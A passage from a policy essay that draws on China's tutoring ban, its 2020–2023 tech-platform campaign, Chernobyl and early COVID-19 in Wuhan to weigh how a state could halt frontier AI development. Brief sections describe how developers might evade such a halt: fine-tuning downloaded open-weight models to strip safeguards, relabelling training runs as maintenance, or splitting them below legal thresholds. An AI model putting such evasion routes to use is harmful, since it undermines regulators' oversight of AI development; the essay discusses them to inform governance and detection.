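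Another problem is that tutoring may drive enforcement. A city where illegal lessons are spreading will have more inspections and more news about violations, and so a higher score on the enforcement index. Liu and colleagues found that later enforcement did not predict tutoring in 2020, which suggests that the strict cities were not different before the ban. The test cannot rule out that officials responded to a surge in tutoring after the ban. When the team repeated the analysis on an older national survey with far fewer children, the results were mostly in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

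Academic tutoring therefore probably fell nationwide, though by much less than the company closures suggest, and became more expensive and more private. Wei's study is better evidence of the national decline, while Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of how families got around the rules.

### Quiet relaxation

Enforcement weakened within three years. The education ministry told local governments in January 2024 to tighten it, but by the end of the year people in the industry told Reuters that officials had tacitly agreed to let tutoring grow. Inspections had become less frequent, and the number of active licences held by for-profit extracurricular centres rose by 11.4% between January and June 2024. In August the State Council included education services in a plan to boost consumer spending. Analysts linked the change to the weak economy and high youth unemployment, which the ban had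 worsened by destroying a large source of graduate jobs.

Companies had also renamed what they taught. They sold mathematics as "logical thinking", and an English school in Zhejiang began teaching science in English. One mother recalled that tutors used to close the curtains during class but no longer did. In a survey reported by Caixin Global (2025), more than 35% of parents had enrolled preschool children in academic tutoring or intended to, although the 2021 order also banned tutoring at that age.

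Some of the demand moved into legal products. Chinese families bought 6.3 million learning tablets in 2025, worth 19.9 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies before the ban, reported quarterly revenue of $1.52 billion in October 2025, up 6.1% from a year earlier, and had 530,000 students in non-academic classes, according to the business news site DoNews.

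The authorities were still enforcing the ban in 2026. Zhengzhou ran a three-month campaign against illegal tutoring that summer, and DoNews reported in July that inspectors at a New Oriental site had found a teacher explaining the volume of a cone and told the site to send its pupils home. Staff replied that they were only supervising children who used learning tablets, and the inspectors said they would have to determine whether it was supervision or tutoring. People in one classroom had switched off the lights and locked the door when the inspectors knocked. In October the education ministry held a national meeting on making the policy routine and long-term, according to China Education Daily (2026). On 2 December the two general offices that had issued the original order again called for strict control of academic tutoring, in guidelines published by Xinhua.

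China's leadership eased enforcement without needing a vote or having to announce the change. Tsebelis's theory predicts this weakness at the fifth step, maintaining the halt. It also affects the sixth step, convincing other countries that the halt is holding. A foreign government that read only the published rules would have seen no change between 2021 and 2026, although conditions in the classrooms changed considerably.

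Democracies have struggled with the same demand. South Korea has tried to restrain tutoring since the 1960s and imposed an evening curfew on tutoring companies in 2006. A later study cited by Liu and colleagues calls the curfew "another failure" in its title. China's government closed companies much faster, but neither government removed the competition for places at good schools and universities that made parents want tutors.

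### What AI work could go underground

Tutoring survived the ban because it needs little more than a teacher and a pupil. When the companies closed, teachers could still work in customers' homes. A developer could not split a frontier training run among private homes in the same way, because such runs need large sites. The Chinese government's record with tutoring companies suggests that it could close those sites within months if it wanted to.

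The researchers who worked at those sites would be more like the tutors. They would still know which methods had worked, and a few could continue small experiments in private. Their progress would probably be slow, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and they could not test it on large models. But they could use what they knew if the halt ended or a sponsor offered them a large site, perhaps abroad.

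Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, would be even harder to stop. Anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could fine-tune it on a few rented or privately owned chips, for example to remove its safeguards or improve it at a particular task. A ban on large training runs would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of misuse. However, fine-tuning starts from what the existing model can do, so it is a less effective way to produce a new generation of models. Developers who wanted larger gains would need more chips, which would make them easier to find.

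Underground AI work would also cost more. Hidden teams would have trouble raising money, hiring openly or buying chips in bulk, just as hidden tutors gave up large classes and advertising. Making the work smaller and more expensive may be enough for a government that only wants to slow frontier AI. But cutting the number of people working on it by a quarter or a third would do little to reassure a government that fears what a single team might do with a dangerous model.

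Developers could also evade a ban without hiding their large AI sites. The Zhengzhou inspectors could not immediately tell whether the lesson was illegal, even while standing in the classroom. A developer could similarly describe a forbidden training run as maintenance of an existing model, or split it into stages that each fall below the legal threshold. Inspectors would therefore need a precise legal definition of training as well as access to the operator's records.

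## China's campaign against its technology platforms, 2020 to 2023

Unlike bitcoin miners and tutoring companies, the companies behind China's largest online services, known as platforms, had many defenders in the central government. Alibaba ran the biggest shopping sites, Tencent led in games and messaging, Didi led in ride-hailing, and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, handled payments and small loans. The state had used its internet firewall to shield them from foreign rivals, and in May 2020 the premier still promised platforms lenient regulation in his annual report. Regulators began their campaign against them that autumn. It is the closest Chinese parallel to a frontier AI slowdown, which would also restrict a few national champions.

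### Ten days from speech to suspension

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, told a conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. Ant was about to sell shares worth $35 billion, in what would have been the world's largest stock-market listing. *Agility Over Stability* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2021) traces the conflict further back, to stricter rules that the central bank had been drafting for companies like Ant since 2018. Banks supplied much of the money for Ant's loans and bore the losses when borrowers defaulted, while Ant kept a large share of the interest. If banks got into trouble, the central bank would have to rescue them.

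The state acted within days of the speech. On 31 October, Liu He's financial committee decided that similar financial businesses should face the same rules. On 2 November, the central bank and the regulators for banking, securities and foreign exchange summoned Ma and two other executives, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020). The same day, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30% of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. On 3 November, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin.

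The legal basis for suspending Ant's listing was weak. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites Article 26 of the trial rules for listings on its technology board and Article 60 of its own review rules. The exchange reasoned that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing because regulators had summoned Ma and the regulatory environment had changed. The exchange's later *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes the withdrawal of the share offer as a decision by Ant and its underwriters.

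The securities regulator had earlier fast-tracked Ant's listing, which was expected to bring prestige to Shanghai's new technology board. One agency was therefore speeding up the listing while another tried to restrain the company, which broadly fits Lieberthal and Lampton's model. The top leadership could settle the disagreement within a week, but only after it turned its attention to the matter.

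### A fine, a delisting and a licence freeze

On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, announced an investigation into Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) under Article 17.1(4) of the Anti-Monopoly Law, according to the law firm CMS. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China. The law allowed between 1% and 10%, according to TechNode's *China regulator fines Alibaba $2.8 billion for antitrust violations* (2021). The case took less than four months, whereas large cases of this kind had previously taken years.

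Didi raised $4.4 billion when it listed in New York at the end of June 2021, although the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had reportedly urged it to review its data security first. Two days later the agency opened a cybersecurity review under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. App stores had to remove Didi's apps, which stopped it from registering new users. That November, regulators asked its executives to plan to delist from the New York exchange, according to Fortune's *China's regulators, in an unprecedented move, ask Didi to develop plans* (2021). Didi told shareholders that it could not resume normal operations unless it delisted, as Feng reported in *Didi asks shareholders to approve delisting in New York to satisfy Beijing*. The shareholders agreed in May 2022, by which time the company had lost about $70 billion in market value.

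In July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The agency also cited the Data Security Law. Both laws had come into force after the review began, but the agency applied them anyway, saying the violations had continued. It also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" but withheld the national-security findings, as Webster's translation of the decision (2022) shows.

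Didi's behaviour counts against the idea that fear of the state makes Chinese companies restrain themselves. Its managers had watched the state stop Ant's listing eight months earlier, and they still went ahead with their own.

The National Press and Publication Administration could restrain video game companies without accusing them of anything, because they need its licence to publish a game in China. It stopped granting licences in July 2021 and resumed in April 2022. Cao and Li reported for the South China Morning Post that none of the first 45 games then approved came from Tencent or NetEase, the two largest producers. Tencent went 18 months without a major licence, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022). Officials could delay AI releases in the same way by leaving filings unanswered.

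### How regulators got compliance

Regulators applied much of the pressure through summonses and instructions rather than fines. After punishing Alibaba, the antitrust authority and other agencies summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their conduct, a process officials call rectification. All of them published pledges to obey. Alibaba also received sixteen instructions on matters such as data protection and handling disputes. These had no legal force and went well beyond the case, but the company had to report on its compliance for three years. Ant was slower to comply. Regulators met with it in December 2020, then called it back in April 2021 with stricter demands because it had changed too little.

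Ma dropped out of public view for about three months after the suspension. In January 2023 Ant announced a change in voting rights that ended his control. Two other founders, Colin Huang of the shopping company Pinduoduo and Zhang Yiming of TikTok's parent ByteDance, gave up their top posts in 2021, though neither said officials had pushed him out.

State investors also took small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reported that a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. It also reported that the subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as an official at the agency. Similar stakes in ByteDance and the social network Weibo gave the government a director, a veto over important decisions and more say over content, Zhang told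 Global Finance. A director with a veto might have stopped Didi's listing. But in a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang warned against overstating these directors' influence, since they mainly oversee content at media companies.

### What an American company could have done

Alibaba waived its rights to comment, mount a defence and have a hearing, so the regulator could decide four days after presenting its charges, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The company then had 60 days to appeal, as JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021) notes. In an open letter after the decision, it thanked the government for "sound government regulation and service". Two months later, an American judge dismissed antitrust suits that the federal government and a group of states had brought against Facebook.

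An American company can also fight a regulator through advertising, friendly legislators and the press. Ma's speech was about as close as a Chinese executive came to doing so, and a newspaper tied to the central bank spent three days rebutting it. In private, the Chinese companies had considerable influence. Tencent's founder submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature, and well-connected investors and academics carried messages to officials. Before the campaign, Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give the central bank customers' loan data, saying customers had not consented.

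The lack of legal resistance saved the state months, but it also meant that no court tested the evidence against Didi, and outsiders never learned what the danger to national security was. If China halted an AI model in the same way, foreign governments would have trouble telling whether it had found a real hazard or was settling a domestic quarrel.

### The reversal

At first, the state could absorb the campaign's economic damage. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and officials believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1%, largely because of COVID lockdowns and a property crisis, and the campaign weakened the economy further. A Rhodium Group analyst reported in a forum held by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, that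 hiring at the leading platforms had halved in the year to December 2021.

Officials signalled several times in 2022 and early 2023 that the campaign was easing. Regulators resumed issuing game licences in April 2022, and in May Liu He spoke in support of the platforms' healthy development. At their annual economic conference in December, China's leaders urged the platforms to create jobs and compete abroad. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the top banking regulator, called the rectification of 14 platforms' financial businesses "basically complete", and Didi began accepting new users again.

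The first signals of a reversal came before Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and before the release of ChatGPT that November persuaded Chinese leaders that they had fallen behind. Economic worries therefore probably started the reversal, and technological competition gave leaders a reason to continue it. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

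On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had just released an AI model close to the American frontier. Ma's invitation suggested that the leadership had forgiven him, or at least wanted investors to think so.

### Pendulum, repair or party control

Zhang attributes the episode to a political system that swings between laxity and crackdown, and compares it to a controller that can only switch fully on or fully off. China's top leaders have great power but little time or expertise, so they rely on agencies whose officials seek their superiors' approval. While the leaders favour growth, officials avoid confronting successful companies and pass little bad news up the hierarchy, and censorship limits public complaints. Problems therefore grow until they look like a crisis. When the leaders signal a crackdown,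 agencies compete to show loyalty and widen their authority, and courts do not restrain them.

In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) interprets the campaign as a more deliberate repair of the industry, with six policy goals ranging from financial stability to limiting foreign risks. A Leiden lecturer makes a similar case in the DigiChina forum and rejects the word "crackdown". The campaign barely touched robotics and semiconductors, venture investment in Chinese technology hit a record in 2021, and officials had published many of their plans by 2019.

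Others see the campaign as a reassertion of party control. The Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party "systematically reasserted its power" over the leading companies when it felt confident enough. In a report carried by Egypt Independent, the investor Brock Silvers called the later easing "a concession to economic reality" that left the goal of control in place. Zhang rejects the view that the campaign was a deliberate assault on private business, arguing that regulators had legitimate grounds in each case.

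The timing of the golden shares supports the control reading, since the state was still acquiring them in the month when Guo declared the financial clean-up nearly finished. But a single plan for control would not explain why the securities regulator sped up Ant's listing or why the leadership let Didi list in New York. Zhang's theory explains both decisions better, but it explains later events less well. According to Caixin's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025), by early 2025 regulators were again scrutinising platforms' prices, algorithms and treatment of workers, without anything like the shock of 2021. This looks more like the lasting supervision that Creemers's side of the debate expected.

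### From platforms to AI developers

A united Chinese leadership could very probably stop a frontier developer's next release within days and humble its founder within months. The platforms had more money and customers than most AI developers, yet they resisted little. The campaign is weaker evidence about stopping AI development itself, because regulators never told a leading platform to give up its main business. Alibaba's executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusive contracts would materially harm the company, and by 2024 Alibaba and Didi had lost only a little market share. By contrast, a ban on large training runs would forbid the work a frontier developer's future depends on.

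The state also used its new leverage to push the platforms towards technologies it wanted. Alibaba, Baidu and others stepped up investment in AI and chip design, so the state's power over these companies helped speed up work that a slowdown would restrain. The government later barred the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country and blocked the company's sale, but these interventions concerned who would own the technology, not how fast it should advance.

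Restrictions on companies lasted longest in finance. Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and accept supervision as a financial holding company. The central bank had reason to keep up the pressure after the campaign faded because it would have to deal with a banking failure. An AI slowdown would need an agency with a similar stake in preventing disaster and enough standing to resist the ministries responsible for growth. According to Zhang, those ministries won the argument over China's rules for generative AI in 2023. Regulators approved 11 companies' services within two weeks of the rules taking effect.

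According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Chinese leaders have tightened control over technology when they felt strong and loosened it when they felt behind. If that pattern holds, they would be most willing to slow AI when China was level with or ahead of the United States, which is when Washington would be most reluctant to slow down too. Yukyung Yeo, reviewing Zhang's later book *High Wire* (2024), doubts that competition will restrain China's regulators, because the leadership cares so much about controlling online content. But the leadership can censor a model's public output while encouraging developers to train more powerful models.

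## Chernobyl and the warnings that did not reach its operators

The Chinese government could see bitcoin mines, tutoring companies and platforms for itself before it acted against them. Only a few engineers might know that an AI model is dangerous, so a state could stop it only if their findings reached someone with the power to act. The Soviet nuclear industry failed to pass on this kind of warning. When a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, its operators did not know that the emergency shutdown system could speed up the reaction, although the reactor's designers had known for more than two years.

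*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the fullest account of who knew about the warnings. It is often called INSAG-7, after the International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group that wrote it. It revised the group's 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet experts and put most of the blame on the operators. It also reprints the 1991 findings of a Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg.

### A shutdown that could speed up the reaction

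In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators lower them into the core to slow the reaction. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing section. When operators raised a rod all the way, its graphite hung in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down again, the graphite pushed out this water before much of the absorber had entered at the top. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, the reaction could speed up in the lower part of the core for a few seconds.

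The effect was harmless while enough rods were partly inserted, because their absorbing sections began to work at once. It became dangerous when operators had pulled out nearly all the rods, as they might to keep a reactor running at low power. Under these conditions, steam bubbles in an RBMK's cooling water could make the problem worse by strengthening the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. The rods took 18 seconds to reach the bottom.

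Operating rules required staff to shut the reactor down if the absorbing power left in the core fell to the equivalent of 15 control rods. Later calculations showed that at 7 rods, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. Chernobyl's operators had about 8 left when they began testing whether a turbine could still power the cooling pumps as it slowed. They pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms signalled a power surge three seconds later. The IAEA's advisers were not certain what started the surge, but they thought the falling rods had probably contributed decisively.

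### A decade of warnings

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had destroyed one of the tubes holding the fuel. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, set up a commission. But its members understood that the design was to blame, according to Shteynberg's commission. In May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific adviser, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The industry installed one only after Chernobyl.

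The Leningrad accident did lead to the 15-rod rule. Anatoly Dyatlov was the deputy chief engineer who supervised the Chernobyl test. In his Nuclear Engineering International article *How it was*, he wrote that staff thought the rule was meant to help them control how power was distributed in the core, and that the reactor's documentation never mentioned the danger to the shutdown system. Dyatlov had gone to prison for his part in the Chernobyl accident and had an interest in saying this, but Shteynberg's commission reached the same conclusion.

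In late 1983 engineers measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a reduction in power might strengthen the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

The chief designer's institute wrote to the plants on 2 February 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, an enthusiasts' website, has published a translation of the letter, whose listed recipients include Chernobyl's director. But the letter was easy to disregard. It called the effect "a known phenomenon" and said that engineers had never observed it when they dropped all the rods together, because some rods were always partway in. It proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods.

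Nobody added this limit to the operating procedures. It would have been a poor safeguard anyway. Shteynberg's commission found that it would have let operators run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods. The designers and the Kurchatov Institute knew about the flaw, and the plant's director had probably received the letter, but nobody told the operators on shift what danger the 15-rod rule was meant to prevent.

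Party leaders also heard about problems at the plant from the KGB, the Soviet security service. In February 1979 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported construction faults at Chernobyl (Wilson Center, *Chernobyl*). The party's machine-building department wrote its own report a month later (*List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*, 1986). In May 1983 a Moscow KGB officer called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous nuclear plants (Samoylov, 1983). But the KGB sent its reports to the party rather than to the ministry or to specialists, according to LB.ua (2026). The leaders therefore received general alarms, but the reactor operators never got the specific warning they needed.

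### The first 36 hours

The energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was badly wrong. It said the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., the core was being cooled, and the nearby town of Pripyat did not need evacuating, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The plant's director had told Moscow that the reactor was undamaged. A writer named Gubarev later told the party leadership in a secret letter that the radiation danger in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

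A government commission left for Chernobyl that day. As worse news reached Moscow, the leaders decided to evacuate Pripyat. Buses took the residents away on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. The government still made no national announcement.

On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity on staff, as Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout*. The plant's managers evacuated part of the site, thinking the leak might be their own. Sweden's radiation authority heard about the readings at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency group half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Later that day the Soviet news agency TASS announced, in a few sentences, that an accident had damaged a reactor. UPI (1986) reported that it was the first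 nuclear accident the Soviet Union had acknowledged.

The secrecy continued after the announcement. Only the highest Soviet and East German officials saw the full figures on radiation and casualties, according to an article from Binghamton University based on East German secret-police files. On 8 May the Soviet health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the secret records in 1991, argues that the higher limits explain why hospitals suddenly discharged so many patients.

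The Soviet state was much better at acting on a danger its leaders had accepted than at finding out about one. Once the leadership understood the scale of the disaster, it could mobilise people and equipment in huge numbers. The armed forces had sent 22,500 conscripts to the clean-up by the end of 1986, according to Savranskaya (2020) in the second volume of *Top Secret Chernobyl*.

### Why the warnings stopped

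An official who reports bad news risks punishment, or at least the anger of superiors whose targets it threatens. For the years before Chernobyl, there is clearer evidence that people were rewarded for production than that they were punished for reporting problems. Shteynberg's commission reported that bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to choose electricity output over safety.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building owned the reactor technology and controlled its safety record. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of that ministry. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and have it authorised. The papers for Chernobyl's Unit 4 listed none, and the supervisors approved them. Shteynberg's commission later found that the design violated nine articles of the regulations.

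Secrecy then kept reactor operators from learning about one another's accidents. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, and engineers outside the industry had no data to challenge the official explanation. The ministry could therefore leave the flaw in place without defending the decision to anyone. Officials in Wuhan also delayed reports during the first weeks of COVID-19, so such failures were not unique to the Soviet Union.

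### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

American companies and regulators also failed to pass on a warning. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. A rising water level in one part of the system misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm.

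Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw what could have happened and in early 1978 urged the company to give operators clear instructions to keep the emergency cooling on. An internal memorandum warned that fuel damage at full power was quite possible and perhaps probable. An official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out the same risk in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April, and the company took nine months to reply. None of these warnings reached the companies operating the reactors, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the manufacturer had not told its customers.

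On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core overheated. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a later account by Mike Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, describes how closely the events at the two plants matched.

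The Kemeny Commission found that people in the industry often raised and studied safety problems without resolving them or telling those who most needed to know. It concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". A Kurchatov Institute report later described Chernobyl as "inevitable" too.

### What each country did afterwards

The American failure became public within months. Dunn testified at an open hearing on 18 July 1979, and the Kemeny Commission entered his memoranda as exhibits. Its report that October criticised the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the NRC. But the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in his assessment of the report that the commission had carefully avoided clear answers. In December, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants using staff from other plants and shares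 lessons from incidents.

Soviet leaders quickly learned the truth but kept it secret. On 3 July 1986, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design, according to Savranskaya. The next month, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the cause of the accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. Nuclear Engineering International notes that many nuclear professionals abroad repeated this account. In 1987 a Soviet court convicted plant managers and staff, but it tried none of the reactor's designers.

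Within six weeks of the accident, the industry had announced design changes, including more absorbers in the core and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the control rods. Shteynberg's commission observed that these measures contradicted the official story that the operators alone were to blame. Western analysts worked out the rod effect independently, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987.

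Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, gradually made it easier to criticise the official account. But in November 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing the publication of an engineer's book about the disaster. Shteynberg's findings appeared in 1991, five years after the explosion, and still placed some blame on the operators. So did the IAEA's advisers, who condemned the staff for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected condition.

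### What hierarchy explains

The American case shows that warnings can fail to reach operators even without a dictatorship suppressing them. Three people in three organisations raised the same problem without any threat of prison, and the operators still did not hear about it. The NRC was independent of the manufacturer, but it did not pass on the warning either. Large companies and agencies are hierarchies too, and a warning can get lost in them simply because nobody has a duty to deliver it.

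Soviet officials also gave a false explanation. An investigator can still find an unanswered memorandum in the files, but an official account that blames a manufacturing defect gives other plants a reason to stop looking. The lack of outside accountability also made it easier to waste the lesson of a serious accident. The 1975 accident at Leningrad warned the Soviet industry much as Three Mile Island warned the American one, but the Soviet ministry kept its inquiry secret, and another RBMK, at Chernobyl, exploded just over ten years later. The comparison is imperfect, because American officials could hardly have hidden Three Mile Island even if they had wanted to.

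These cases suggest that outside accountability does little to prevent the first serious accident but much more to prevent later ones. That would help substantially if AI accidents start small and get worse, but not much if the first serious one were catastrophic. Either kind of government could improve its chances of learning about dangers early by requiring developers to report dangerous test results to a regulator that does not also promote the industry, and by making sure that other developers learn of those results.

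Other countries would also find it harder to detect an AI accident than a nuclear one. Fallout from Chernobyl set off Swedish monitors within two days, but a model that behaves dangerously in a private test releases nothing that a foreign instrument can measure. A government could hide such a result for much longer, as the Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme.

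## The first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan

The Chinese government waited more than two months before telling the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS in 2003. The disease, caused by a new coronavirus, killed 774 people worldwide. The government then built a reporting system to prevent the kind of failure that had kept warnings from Chernobyl's operators. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, a hospital could enter a patient's details into a computer and immediately alert health authorities in Beijing.

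When another coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, officials bypassed this system and silenced doctors who raised the alarm. A few weeks later, the same state closed off the city of 11 million people within three days of admitting that the virus spread between humans.

### How officials bypassed the reporting system

Yang (2026) explains in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that the system's designers wanted frontline doctors to reach the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) without going through layers of local officials. In July 2019 the National Health Commission, China's top health agency, rehearsed its response to an imported coronavirus. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, had said that spring he was "very confident" China would not see another SARS.

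Gao learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December. That afternoon, Wuhan's health commission told hospitals to email it their figures on unexplained pneumonia. Hospital staff had to report to their supervisors before sending information higher. A deputy head of China CDC later conceded that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously", according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). In practice, the local branches of the disease-control service answered to local governments, so their staff still needed to please those governments despite the new technology.

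### From the first alarm to the lockdown

On 27 December, Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist in Wuhan, reported that three members of one family had an unexplained pneumonia. She thought it was probably infectious because all three had it. The same day, a genomics company told Wuhan Central Hospital that a sample from another patient contained a new coronavirus. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology for American legislators, records both events.

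On 30 December Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that wrongly identified the virus as SARS. She circled the result and sent a picture of it to colleagues. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, who passed it on to former classmates. Someone also leaked the health commission's notices within minutes of their issue. On 31 December the commission alerted Beijing and publicly announced 27 cases. WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak that day from a translated news story on an American disease-alert website.

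Police announced on 1 January that they had "dealt with" eight people for spreading rumours, and national television repeated the warning. The next day a hospital official told Ai not to discuss the outbreak even with her husband. On 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand for making a false statement. He caught the virus and died on 7 February.

Officials also held back the virus's genome, the genetic sequence that other countries needed to identify cases. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January, but the National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Commission officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four laboratories check the result, according to *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation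 published in the Los Angeles Times.

Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai sequenced the virus's genome on 5 January and published it on 11 January. Government laboratories followed with their own sequences within about a day. Before publication, scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Shanghai officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January, though it is unclear whether this was a punishment.

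Wuhan's health commission reported 59 cases on 5 January. It issued no updates during the city's annual political congress, from 6 to 10 January, then cut the count to 41. It reported no new infections until 17 January, the day a provincial congress ended. National bulletins also showed no new cases between 5 and 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals across the country.

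Thailand's announcement of its first case on 13 January persuaded Beijing to act. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. He called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and told them to prepare for a pandemic, according to internal documents described in an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). The commission issued 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

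On 15 January, the head of China CDC's emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human transmission was low. Three days later, more than 40,000 Wuhan households held a communal banquet, while millions of people were starting to travel for Lunar New Year. AP estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days after the teleconference.

On 20 January the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people, and Xi Jinping issued his first public instruction on it. The National Health Commission reclassified the disease the same day, which gave hospitals and governments the legal power to quarantine people. At 2 a.m. on 23 January Wuhan's authorities announced that public transport would stop at 10 a.m. and that residents could not leave the city. The official count was then 581 cases and 17 deaths.

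The restrictions soon spread far beyond Wuhan. By late February, an estimated 760 million people were under some form of lockdown, Yang wrote in Good Authority. A joint mission by WHO and Chinese experts judged that the measures had rapidly reduced transmission. Swaine (2020) writes that once the leadership recognised the danger, its response sometimes had a "ruthless efficiency".

### What an earlier start might have changed

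In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Lai and colleagues estimated how much the delay worsened the epidemic. Their model sorts people into those who can catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who can infect others, and those who no longer can. The researchers used mobile phone data to estimate movement within and between 340 Chinese cities, and the time between a patient's first symptoms and diagnosis to estimate how long that patient could infect others. They then simulated the epidemic again with the same measures starting on different dates.

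Starting one week earlier would have reduced cases by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. Starting one week later would have tripled them. These estimates are roughly consistent with China CDC's retrospective figures, reported by AP, which show the outbreak growing by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, or by a factor of three to four each week.

In the model, finding and isolating patients early reduced cases the most, and limiting contact between people reduced them nearly as much. Bans on travel between cities did the least because the virus had already left Hubei, the province around Wuhan. The travel bans were the most visible use of state power, but they reduced cases less than the detection work that officials had obstructed in the first weeks of January.

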